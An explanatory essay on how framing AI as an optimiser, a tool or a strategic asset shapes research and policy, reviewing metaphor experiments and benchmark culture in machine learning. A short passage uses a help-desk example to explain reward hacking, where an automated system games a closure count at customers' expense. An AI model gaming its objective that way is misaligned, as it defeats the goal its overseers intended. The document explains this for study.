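# How framing AI as an optimiser, a tool or a military asset shapes research and policy priorities

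## What it means to frame AI as an optimiser, a tool or a strategic asset

Framing is describing an issue in a way that makes some of its features, causes and remedies more prominent than others. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work for which people use their intelligence, and people describe it in dozens of competing ways. Researchers who worry about its safety tend to describe an AI system as an optimiser, a process that finds whatever scores best on a stated objective. Manufacturers, regulators and many users describe it as a tool, an instrument or product whose effects depend on its maker and user. Defence ministries describe it as a strategic asset, a source of military and national power to acquire, protect and deny to rivals. All of these descriptions can be true of the same system, but they can lead people to direct money and attention to quite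 different things.

### Framing and metaphor

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In his example, American news coverage during the cold war presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, the rebels' conduct as atheistic aggression and American support for the other side as the remedy. Readers who accepted the diagnosis and the judgement had little left to decide about the remedy. Entman puts as much weight on what a frame omits as on what it includes. He also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, because they bring their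 own beliefs.

Metaphor is a narrower idea. In *Metaphors we live by*, Lakoff and Johnson (2003; first published 1980) describe its essence as understanding one kind of thing in terms of another. English speakers, for example, understand argument in terms of war. They attack positions, defend claims, and win or lose. The comparison guides how people argue, but it hides the cooperative side of arguing, in which an opponent gives up time to try to reach mutual understanding. Lakoff and Johnson insist that the fit is always partial. Time is like money in many respects, but there are no time banks and nobody can get a wasted hour back.

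Metaphor is therefore one of several ways to frame an issue. A definition in a statute or the choice of a statistic can frame an issue without comparing it to anything. Scholars have not always distinguished metaphor from framing, and *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) warns that loose definitions of "frame" lead researchers to credit frames with effects that the underlying theories do not support.

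*Generative metaphor* (Schön, 1993), an essay first published in 1979, examines how descriptions lead to policies. People carry a way of seeing from one area of life into another, and so set the problems they later try to solve. In Donald Schön's example of slum housing, summarised in the Encyclopedia of World Problems' *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, planners who see a slum as a blight or a disease remove it, while those who see it as a natural community look for ways to improve the life already there. Schön thought such disputes were hard to settle with evidence because each side has already selected the facts it regards as relevant.

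Framing also shapes how people approach smaller problems. In *Road to nowhere?*, a study of health-service planning in England, Checkland, Hammond and colleagues (2019) recall another of Schön's cases, in which someone who thinks of a paintbrush as a pump will see improvements that do not occur to someone who thinks of it as a device for spreading liquid. They add that managers who speak of "barriers to change" look for something to remove, when adapting to it might serve them better. With AI, someone who sees the problem as a badly chosen objective will want research into better objectives, someone who sees a defective product will want standards and liability, and someone who sees their country falling behind will want spending, secrecy and export controls.

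### AI as an optimiser

The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *AI is Like…* (2023), by research fellow Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and sets out what each emphasises to policymakers. It groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for or what side-effects it has. "Optimization process" is one of the analogies for how AI works.

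Framing AI as an optimiser compares it to a search that tries or adjusts many possible behaviours and keeps the ones that score best. Machine-learning and AI safety researchers often use this framing, which leads them to ask what the score measures and what the system might do to raise it. Maas notes that it also discourages people from reading human motives into a machine. An optimiser can do damage without any ill will if a harmful action scores well.

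Two terms carry most of the reasoning. An objective is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase or reduce. A proxy is a measurable quantity that they use in place of what people actually care about. Suppose a company wants its help desk to solve customers' problems, but can easily count only the requests that the desk closes. There are four ways to answer a request:

| Way of answering | Requests closed per hour | Problems solved per hour |
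|---|---|---|
| Slow and thorough | 4 | 3 |
| Practised and careful | 6 | 5 |
| Hurried | 10 | 3 |
| Automatic "case closed" message | 40 | 1 |

As long as the staff use only the first two methods, closures are a good guide to solved problems. When closures rise from 4 to 6, solved problems rise from 3 to 5. Now the company installs an automated system, sets closures as its objective and lets it try all four methods. It chooses the automatic message, which raises closures from 6 to 40 but cuts solved problems from 5 to 1. Nothing has malfunctioned. Closures and solved problems rose together across the methods people had tried, but the system searched beyond those methods. A weaker system that never found the automatic message would have stopped at the hurried method, with 3 problems solved, so in this example the better optimiser does more harm.

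This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law also applies outside computing. When British officials judged schools by how many pupils got at least a grade C, schools concentrated on the pupils at the boundary between C and D. AI researchers use the related term "reward hacking" when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

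The natural fix for the help desk is a better objective, perhaps the number of customers who do not have to write again. That may well work, but it does not address who chose the objective, whether customers should be able to reach a person, or whether the company should have automated the desk at all. People who think of AI mainly as an optimiser can spend a long time on the gap between the stated goal and the intended one before they ask who set the goal.

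### AI as a tool

The tool framing compares AI with an instrument that someone uses. Maas places it among the descriptions of how people relate to AI, where it mainly means that an AI system is not a subject, so nobody owes it anything or can blame it for anything. That leaves the practical questions of whether the system works reliably, whether its maker warned of its limits, and whether the user applied it to the job it was supplied for.

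The main strength of the tool framing is that it makes clear who is responsible. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes a 2025 paper by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch on the language of radiology. Calling diagnostic software an "assistant", an "ally" or a "friend" implies that it can bear moral responsibility and begins to blur the duties of the humans involved, whereas calling it a tool keeps the radiologist plainly accountable for the diagnosis.

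The comparison with a tool fits less well when a system acts over many steps with little direction, because the user may not know what it did, let alone have chosen it. The comparison also draws attention to the moment of use. An unused hammer harms nobody, but some of the risks of AI arise during development, before there are any customers. Maas makes this objection to the legal version of this framing, in which AI is a product, and adds that harms to fundamental rights may not fit the category of consumer harm.

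### AI as a strategic asset

Framing AI as a strategic asset likens it to nuclear weapons. Defence and national-security officials are the most natural users of this framing, and Maas says it draws attention to geopolitical effects, development races between states and global proliferation. Officials who think this way ask who is ahead, who controls the necessary chips and expertise, and how to stop a rival from catching up. In one form of this view, the race framing, states or companies compete to be the first to reach a decisive lead. Speed is then the main concern, and Stone notes that safety and ethics can suffer as a result.

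Maas points out that the definition of AI determines which metrics analysts use to compare countries, and so even which country appears to be ahead. For example, a ranking by published papers may differ from a ranking by computing power.

Much of what the strategic-asset framing leaves out is domestic. People who call data "oil" treat it as belonging to whoever extracts it and, by Maas's account, overlook where it came from and whether anyone took it improperly. Similarly, when officials count AI systems as national assets, they leave no obvious place for the citizens on whom agencies use those systems or the workers who build them. The framing also leaves no obvious place for dangers that rivals share, because it treats a rival's setback as a gain.

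These framings describe different aspects of AI, so more than one can apply to the same system. For example, an air force might use AI to rank possible targets. An engineer would ask what the system learned to maximise. If it learned to maximise agreement with past analysts, it will learn their mistakes along with their skill. A military lawyer would ask which officer approved each strike and whether that officer had time to refuse. A defence minister would ask whether a rival has a better system. All three questions are sensible, but the engineer's is a reason to spend months testing the system, while the minister's is a reason to deploy it early. Lawyers have also likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, comparisons with very different consequences under the laws of war.

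### Where metaphors act

In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas identifies five stages at which metaphors can affect the course of a technology, starting with innovation. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns in the Soviet Union denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine. The prevailing view in Soviet science was that computers were only "tools to think with", and researchers turned from humanlike machines to managing large, complex systems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

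Metaphors also affect who studies a technology's impacts. For instance, the analogy between software code and legal text encouraged legal scholars to examine what code means and does in society, which they might otherwise have left to technicians. The evidence that metaphors shape the regulatory agenda is more mixed. Campaigners who emphasised the bodily injuries that weapons inflict helped win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but the same approach achieved less against "killer robots".

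Once an issue is on the agenda, the comparisons people make suggest which policies suit it. In early debates about nanotechnology, people compared it with asbestos and genetically modified organisms, precedents that tend to encourage caution. But this influence has limits. In a 2011 experiment on metaphors for crime, law-and-order policies remained the most popular response whichever metaphor people read.

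The last stage is legislation and the courts, where lawyers routinely reason by analogy. In class actions over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, the plaintiffs called the systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Critics said the systems store no such copies and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. If a court accepts the collage comparison, the case centres on copying, whereas under the inspector comparison training may be fair use or fall outside copyright altogether.

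The copyright dispute is a stronger example than the Soviet case. The link between metaphor and outcome is direct and easy to see, because the parties argue openly about which comparison the law should adopt. In the Soviet case, the political campaign came before the philosophers' verdict on thinking machines, so the metaphor may have been little more than a philosophical restatement of a decision already made.

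### Cause or justification

The main difficulty with any claim that a framing shaped a priority is that people may choose a framing because it suits a priority they already hold. For example, social media platforms have resisted the label "media companies" and preferred "technology companies", presumably because the label can decide which regulations apply.

The motive for framing AI in a particular way need not be commercial. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Among other things, the professionals disagreed about whether AI is a passive tool or something closer to a "digital mind". They also used framings to cope with problems they already had, such as assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society or trading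 one goal against another. This is good evidence that people use framings for practical purposes, but it does not establish how often a framing changes what they go on to do.

Entman goes further and calls the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", a record of which interests won the contest to define an issue. He also treats frames as a cause of later political decisions. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American political elites tacitly agreed to discuss only two responses to Iraq: war soon, or sanctions with war likely later. Journalists did not treat negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as newsworthy, so the idea gained few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

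Three questions help to separate these possibilities, and one of the review's cases illustrates them. For more than a decade, the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this description expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command, which is responsible for military operations in computer networks.

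A framing can help to produce a priority only if it comes first. If officers were already speaking of a new domain of warfare before anyone proposed a command for it, the description could have helped to produce the command. If the phrase spread only as they sought approval, it looks more like a way to win support. Dated documents by the people who took the decision are better evidence of the order than later recollections.

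Interests or events might also explain the outcome. Military organisations have reasons to want new missions and budgets, and a military that depended on vulnerable networks might have built a cyber command whatever it called the internet. The framing could still have played a part, but these explanations leave less of the outcome for it to explain. If a country with similar interests but a different vocabulary made the same choice, the vocabulary probably mattered little.

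Every description leaves something out, so a useful account of what a framing hides has to name something that people at the time could have considered and that another framing would have made prominent. For the internet, the alternative in common use was the phrase "information superhighway", which suggested nationally funded infrastructure under federal regulation. The military has no special claim to be in charge of such infrastructure.

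## Experiments on whether wording changes policy preferences

If descriptions of AI influence what governments fund and regulate, some of that influence should show up in experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to read the same facts in different words, then ask them what ought to be done. Random assignment prevents people from choosing the wording that suits their existing views, so any reliable difference between the groups must come from the text. Few such experiments concern AI, and the best known is about crime.

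### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Among students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

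A second experiment, with 253 people online, changed only one word, so that crime was either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. The gap was almost as large, at 71% to 54%. Only 3% of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most of the rest pointed to the statistics.

Two further tests suggest how the metaphor might work. In one, people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with no such metaphor. Their proposals did not differ, so the word apparently has to describe crime to have an effect. In the other, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked different participants to choose one of four issues to investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor was in the first sentence of the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to look into the police or the prisons, but there was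 no such gap when it was in the last sentence. They infer that an early metaphor influences how people interpret the facts that follow.

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two researchers had people choose policies from a list. They again found that the metaphor people read affected their choices, even among those who could not remember which one it was.

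### Failed replications and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the earlier studies had no neutral version for comparison. They also suspected that other phrases in the report, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", were reinforcing the metaphor. They therefore added a version that called crime a "problem", and another set of texts without the supporting phrases. Participants ranked five policy measures. Steen and colleagues ran the experiment once in Dutch and three times in American English, and none of the runs showed any effect of the metaphor.

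The first three runs, with about 250 people each, could easily have missed a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026 people. Each person scored from 0, if their top two measures were both reforms, to 2, if both were enforcement. The average was 1.05 for the beast wording, 1.09 for the virus wording and 1.10 for the plain problem wording.

Steen and colleagues found that people leaned more towards enforcement after reading the report than before, whichever version they read. In the first American run, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. The researchers suggest that reading about crime is enough to make people want tougher measures. However, the question before the report was about the country's ten largest cities, while the question after it was about one city with soaring crime, so the change of question may explain some of the shift.

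In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in reply that the failure came from how one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, was classified. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had done before. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), 35 people had rated it 59 in the earlier work, but 242 people rated it 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and combined data from the fourth run with a new experiment, the beast group was slightly more likely to choose enforcement. Under the old classification, the same data had pointed the other way. They then ran a test with only two options, more street patrols or educational reform.

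The table shows how many people in each group preferred enforcement. The percentages for Steen and colleagues come from adding up the first choices they report for both sets of texts in their largest run.

| Test | People | Beast | Virus | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, several phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
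| Steen and colleagues 2014, largest run | 1,026 | 52.8% | 55.2% | −2.4 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, combined data, reclassified | 876 | 34.0% | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, two options | 521 | 61.0% | 53.4% | 7.6 |

The effect is fragile because it changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer. The two-option test avoids that problem and is the best evidence in the reply, but if the metaphor made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in 25. In the same test, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats preferred patrols, a difference of about 22 points. The metaphor's effect in this 2015 test was about a third as large, whereas in 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had described it as larger than the difference between the parties.

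Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, put the original open question to 115 students and graduates and reported a successful replication. Their result depends on excluding the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, and on using a statistical test for a difference in only one direction. When they included the mixed answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

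A single metaphor can probably shift some people's answers a little, but the first experiment's 18-point gap is likely a large overestimate. There is reason to test metaphors for AI separately, because people have firm views about crime, and Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter more when readers need it to understand an unfamiliar subject.

### Arguments about an arms race

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 US survey in which Zhang and Dafoe tested messages about military competition in AI. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles. In the first, a senior National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic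 war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The messages did little to change people's answers, except that those who read Musk's warning agreed less with military investment.

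Zhang and Dafoe report this fall as 27%, but they do not specify in their discussion of the result what it is 27% of. The figure does not necessarily mean that 27 in every 100 people changed their minds. If it is a percentage of the average rating, its meaning depends on how they numbered the answers. For example, an average answer a little above neutral might be 0.6 on a scale from −2 to 2, where a 27% fall would be less than a fifth of a point. The same answer would be 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, where a 27% fall would be almost a full point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the warning reduced support for military spending, but poor evidence of how much.

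The experiment also does not show how the race framing itself affects opinion, because even the people who saw no article had just read about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe compared arguments within that framing. The official's message may have added so little because respondents had already read the premise of his argument. The speakers differed as well as the messages. Musk and Hawking both warned of war, yet only Musk's warning had a clear effect, and the experiment cannot establish whether the reason was the speaker, the appeal to common humanity or chance.

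Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans, on average, weakly agreed with both policies, and that people's answers about one were almost unrelated to their answers about the other. People who read Musk's warning were more likely to treat the two as alternatives. The warning seems to have made people see a trade-off, which a change of vocabulary alone would not normally do.

### AI as an agent or a tool

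"Tool" is already a familiar way to describe AI. Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI in *From tools to thieves* (2025), and "tool" was among the 20 dominant metaphors in more than 12,000 responses. The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that advises campaigners on how to communicate, found in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) that the public generally understands technology as a tool for making life easier. People who think this way tend to blame AI's harms on whoever misused it, and to overlook the companies that made it and the case for regulating them. The tool framing looks worse here than in the radiology example, where calling software a tool kept a professional accountable.

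In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), psychologists Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor tested whether wording changes whom people blame. They wrote two accounts of "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One account described the chatbot as an agent that knew things, tried to help and made an error. The other described it as an instrument that a company had created and that generated a recommendation. The 122 American students who remained after exclusions had rated how responsible the chatbot, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

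On average, the wording made almost no difference. The chatbot scored 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version. Differences appeared only when Petersen and Almor used a statistical model that included each student's reported experience with AI. In that model, less experienced students held the chatbot more responsible when it was described as an agent.

Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agent wording led students of all experience levels to hold the company less responsible, which would matter a great deal for liability. The simple averages do not support this conclusion. The company scored 72 in the agent version and 69 in the instrument version, a small difference in the opposite direction. Petersen and Almor reasonably consider averages a poor guide here because many ratings clustered at values such as 0, 50 and 100. Still, the effect appears only in their statistical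 model, and most of the 122 students reported little experience of AI, so the finding needs to be replicated before it informs policy.

In a much larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found little sign that such wording matters. They gave American adults seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films or products). Each set of articles was edited into two versions with the same content but different wording. In one version, for example, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether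 AI will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can support either the presence or the absence of an effect. When they combined the data for both technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured the conclusion that human-like wording made no meaningful difference, and the other was inconclusive. Their final sample of 815 people makes this stronger evidence than the "Dr. A.I." study, but it covers only the immediate effects of one reading session.

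Of the 815 people, 97 read a different set of articles, about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they took a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because it compares the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, which could explain some of the drop in confidence. The result on society is more convincing because that question stayed the same. The evidence on whether these readers had become more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though they had just read about catastrophic risks.

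### Words and arguments together

Advocates who change a word usually also supply causes, victims and remedies. The FrameWorks Institute tested fuller messages of this kind in three online surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Participants read one of 32 short messages or, in the control groups, no message.

Two of the messages FrameWorks Institute tested used the metaphor of an echo. In the first, AI results echo society's biases. In the second, they echo the interests of powerful people in a society where everyone else has little control. Readers were asked how far they agreed that biased generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, causes harm. Agreement was 1.75% higher than in the control group for the first message (not significant) and 6.5% higher for the second (significant). This comparison comes close to separating the effect of a metaphor from that of an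 argument. Because both messages used the same metaphor, the claim about power probably accounts for most of the second message's effect.

The institute also recommends saying that AI "amplifies" bias. That message reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4%. It had a similar-sized effect on the belief that biased AI causes harm, but that effect was only marginally significant.

These results are easy to overstate. Both echo messages told readers that AI causes real harm, and the survey then asked whether they agreed. Some people may simply have repeated what they had just read. The control groups read nothing, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of a good metaphor from the effect of reading any information about bias. With 32 messages and several outcomes for each, a few differences would also look significant by chance.

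The largest gap in the evidence linking wording to policy preferences is missing results. FrameWorks asked participants whether they supported specific measures, including limits on the data companies may collect, a right to sue over harmful AI products and a new federal department for AI. Neither its main brief nor its methods supplement gives the results. In separate interviews, some participants suggested more government regulation after reading the amplification metaphor, but this is much weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly chosen groups.

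The same research shows how a framing can draw attention away from a concern. FrameWorks recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and is not aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who read this definition became less worried about AI taking over and talked more about human control. FrameWorks considers this a success because it leaves more room to discuss bias and inequality, though it warns that the definition could make AI seem objective. However, a system does not need to be conscious to pursue a badly chosen objective, as the automated help desk showed. A researcher who worries about losing control of AI would therefore consider the definition falsely reassuring, even if it may be useful to a campaigner who wants the public to think about discrimination.

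### From survey respondents to institutions

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI. Some emails presented it as a matter of economic and geopolitical competition, others as one of social and ethical consequences. The researchers also varied whether the email told a story or offered expert information, and the two attracted about the same engagement, measured by actions such as clicking on a link. Such actions are a better guide to political attention than a survey of students, but a legislator who clicks on a link about competition with China may still vote against a military budget.

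Wording could affect officials and researchers less than it affects survey participants. A procurement officer has a budget, a legal mandate and colleagues who will object to a bad decision. An AI researcher knows far more about the subject than someone who has just read a paragraph on it, and has probably already heard several competing descriptions. Survey participants can also favour both military investment and cooperation without choosing between them, whereas a government has to decide how much to spend on each.

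But short experiments could also miss large effects. Hou and colleagues note that small changes might add up when people meet the same language repeatedly, or matter because writing about AI reaches so many readers. In a laboratory or a ministry, people may hear one description of their work every day for years. In one test from the beast and virus studies, the framing seemed to affect what participants chose to investigate, although the test involved 178 people and Steen and colleagues did not try to repeat it. If a framing does affect which questions people ask first, it could influence a research programme long before anyone expresses a policy preference.

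Institutions also act on framings without persuading anyone. Suppose a ministry sets up a fund for projects that help the country stay ahead of its rivals in AI. An applicant who thinks the race is a mistake still has to explain how the project will help to win it, and the official who reads the application has to score that answer. Both might say in a survey that they don't believe in the race, but the money would still go to the projects that fit it best.

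## Benchmark scores as the goal of machine-learning research

AI researchers see their work described by a table of test scores, with the best method at the top, more often than by any metaphor. In such a table, progress means a higher score. This fits the idea of AI as an optimiser, because researchers build the systems in the table by minimising a number called the loss.

### From a loss to a leaderboard

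In machine learning, engineers adjust software to fit examples instead of writing out rules. A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training example, a loss measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The training software averages the losses, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process, often millions of times.

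A model can achieve a low loss by memorising its training examples. Researchers therefore hold back a test set that the model has never seen, and report a score such as accuracy, the percentage of answers it gets right. Laboratories can't directly compare results from different tests, so they compare AI systems on a benchmark, a shared and fixed set of tasks with a score.

Training uses the loss as a proxy for accuracy, which is hard to optimise directly because a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the number of right answers unchanged. Accuracy on the test set is itself a proxy for usefulness. Hundreds of research groups then try changes and publish the ones that raise the score, so the field as a whole also optimises a proxy, and Goodhart's law can apply to it as well as to a single system.

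### DARPA's common task method

Shared tests spread through language research largely because a funder wanted them. In 1966 an American committee chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs reported that machine translation had delivered little for its cost. Three years later Pierce published a scathing letter about speech recognition, complaining that its researchers could make impressive claims without learning anything reliable. American funding for both subjects shrank.

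The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, resumed funding speech and language research in the mid-1980s. Its programme manager Charles Wayne needed a way to show that the funding was producing progress. Under what became known as the common task method, every funded group worked on the same data, a government standards agency scored their systems with a fixed metric, and all the groups saw one another's results.

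For speech, the metric was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. A system that makes five substitutions, three omissions and two insertions in a 100-word passage has an error rate of 10%. One early shared dataset consisted of spoken questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. DARPA later also supported similar contests in extracting information from written text.

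DARPA adopted the score to solve a problem of accountability, not because of a theory about language. Once the score existed, it favoured methods that researchers could tune against it, and statistical methods gained ground on systems built from hand-written linguistic rules.

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and analysed citations, authorship and wording in the field's archive of papers. The interviewees recognised recurring cycles in the field's history but also described shifts with no historical parallel, including changes in benchmark culture and in the software that researchers share. Gururaja and colleagues argue that incentives and infrastructure shape the field alongside its culture, which suggests that benchmarks were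 not the only influence. The interviews record how researchers experienced these changes, but they can't establish what the field would have studied without shared benchmarks.

### What researchers present as valuable

A more direct way to find out what a field rewards is to read how researchers justify their work in its most successful papers. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions of the 100 most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand, recording which properties each sentence presented as desirable in machine-learning research. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights, so as not to miss them, and added other values as they found them.

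Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers. It was followed by generalisation, meaning that a method works on new data or tasks (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Birhane and colleagues also classified how each paper dealt with society:

| Treatment in the paper | Share of papers |
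|---|---|
| No mention of a societal need | 68% |
| States a need without justifying the connection | 17% |
| Justifies the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Justifies the connection rigorously | 4% |
| No mention of possible negative effects | 98% |

Only one of the two papers that mentioned negative effects discussed them. The papers that mentioned none included some on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video.

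One sentence is enough for a paper to count towards the 96% figure, so it does not mean that 96% of these researchers cared only about scores. The sample also has no comparison group, and influential papers in another field, such as steel alloys, might well say a lot about strength and nothing about misuse. The sample ends in 2019, the year before NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work, so the 98% figure may no longer hold.

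Two people annotating the same paper agreed 87% of the time, but most values are absent from most sentences, so some agreement is expected by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was moderate. They agreed more closely on whether a paper addressed social needs and harms, the questions that produced the most striking results.

Researchers' wording is better evidence of a framing. Birhane and colleagues found that researchers used "success", "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for performance and accuracy. An author who writes this way can treat a more accurate system as a better one without arguing for it. Similarly, researchers valued efficiency in 84% of the papers, but valued using few resources in only 15% of those. They usually used "efficiency" to mean the ability to train something larger.

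Companies may have strengthened the priority given to performance, since they can sell systems that score well, but they probably did not create it. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. But 96 of the hundred papers invoked performance, so the value must already have been close to universal in the earlier years, when most of the papers had no company author.

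*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) suggests how the focus on benchmark scores might sustain itself. When researchers value performance, results about performance attract attention, and others choose projects to produce more of them. This is plausible, though a survey of papers from two short periods cannot test it.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 86 publishing venues and 32 subfields between 2013 and 2022. They defined ten values, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and built word lists to detect each value automatically. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Those in computer architecture and operating systems also emphasised performance, along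 with efficiency. In fields that border on other disciplines, such as human-computer interaction and computational biology, abstracts were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention efficiency or novelty.

Other fields also emphasise performance, so the emphasis in AI may owe as much to engineering in general as to the idea of AI as an optimiser. The emphasis varies across computer science, which also makes it harder to argue that machine-learning researchers had no alternative.

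The larger study is weaker on what researchers leave out, because abstracts have little room for possible harms, which authors tend to discuss at the end of a paper if at all. Its word lists were tested on only about 300 sentences and scored between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect, depending on the value being detected. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic methods themselves and found that these favoured values with an obvious vocabulary, such as "outperforms", over those that can be expressed in many ways, such as concern for the people in a dataset.

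### How an average can hide a group

In the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, performance consistently meant the share of correct answers, with every case given equal weight. That sounds neutral, but it can decide which system wins. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 cases, of which 900 come from a majority group and 100 from a minority:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the majority group | 891 of 900 (99%) | 846 of 900 (94%) |
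| Correct in the minority group | 59 of 100 (59%) | 94 of 100 (94%) |
| Correct overall | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |

Model A ranks first because it makes 50 mistakes to model B's 60, but 41 of those 50 affect a minority group that makes up a tenth of the people. Someone in that group has a 41% chance of a wrong answer from model A and a 6% chance from model B. If the benchmark gave the two groups equal weight, model A would score 79% and model B 94%.

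The ranking also depends on who is in the test set, so the people who collected the data may have unintentionally decided which model ranks higher. If *s* is the minority's share of the cases, model A's accuracy is 99 − 40*s* per cent and model B's is always 94%, so the two tie when *s* is one eighth. Model A scores higher when the minority makes up 12% of cases, but model B scores higher at 13%.

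Training can also favour the majority at the minority's expense. If an engineer changes model B into model A, it gets 45 more answers right in the majority and 35 fewer in the minority. Its leaderboard score rises by one percentage point, and if a paper reports only that overall score, readers cannot see the loss.

Model A can be the right choice. If the groups are types of blurred photograph and mistakes harm nobody, users may want fewer errors overall. Equal weighting is a judgement about whose errors matter, and researchers can defend it. Birhane and colleagues criticise the papers for not discussing this choice, although specialists in fairness had already proposed alternatives.

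### The case for benchmarks

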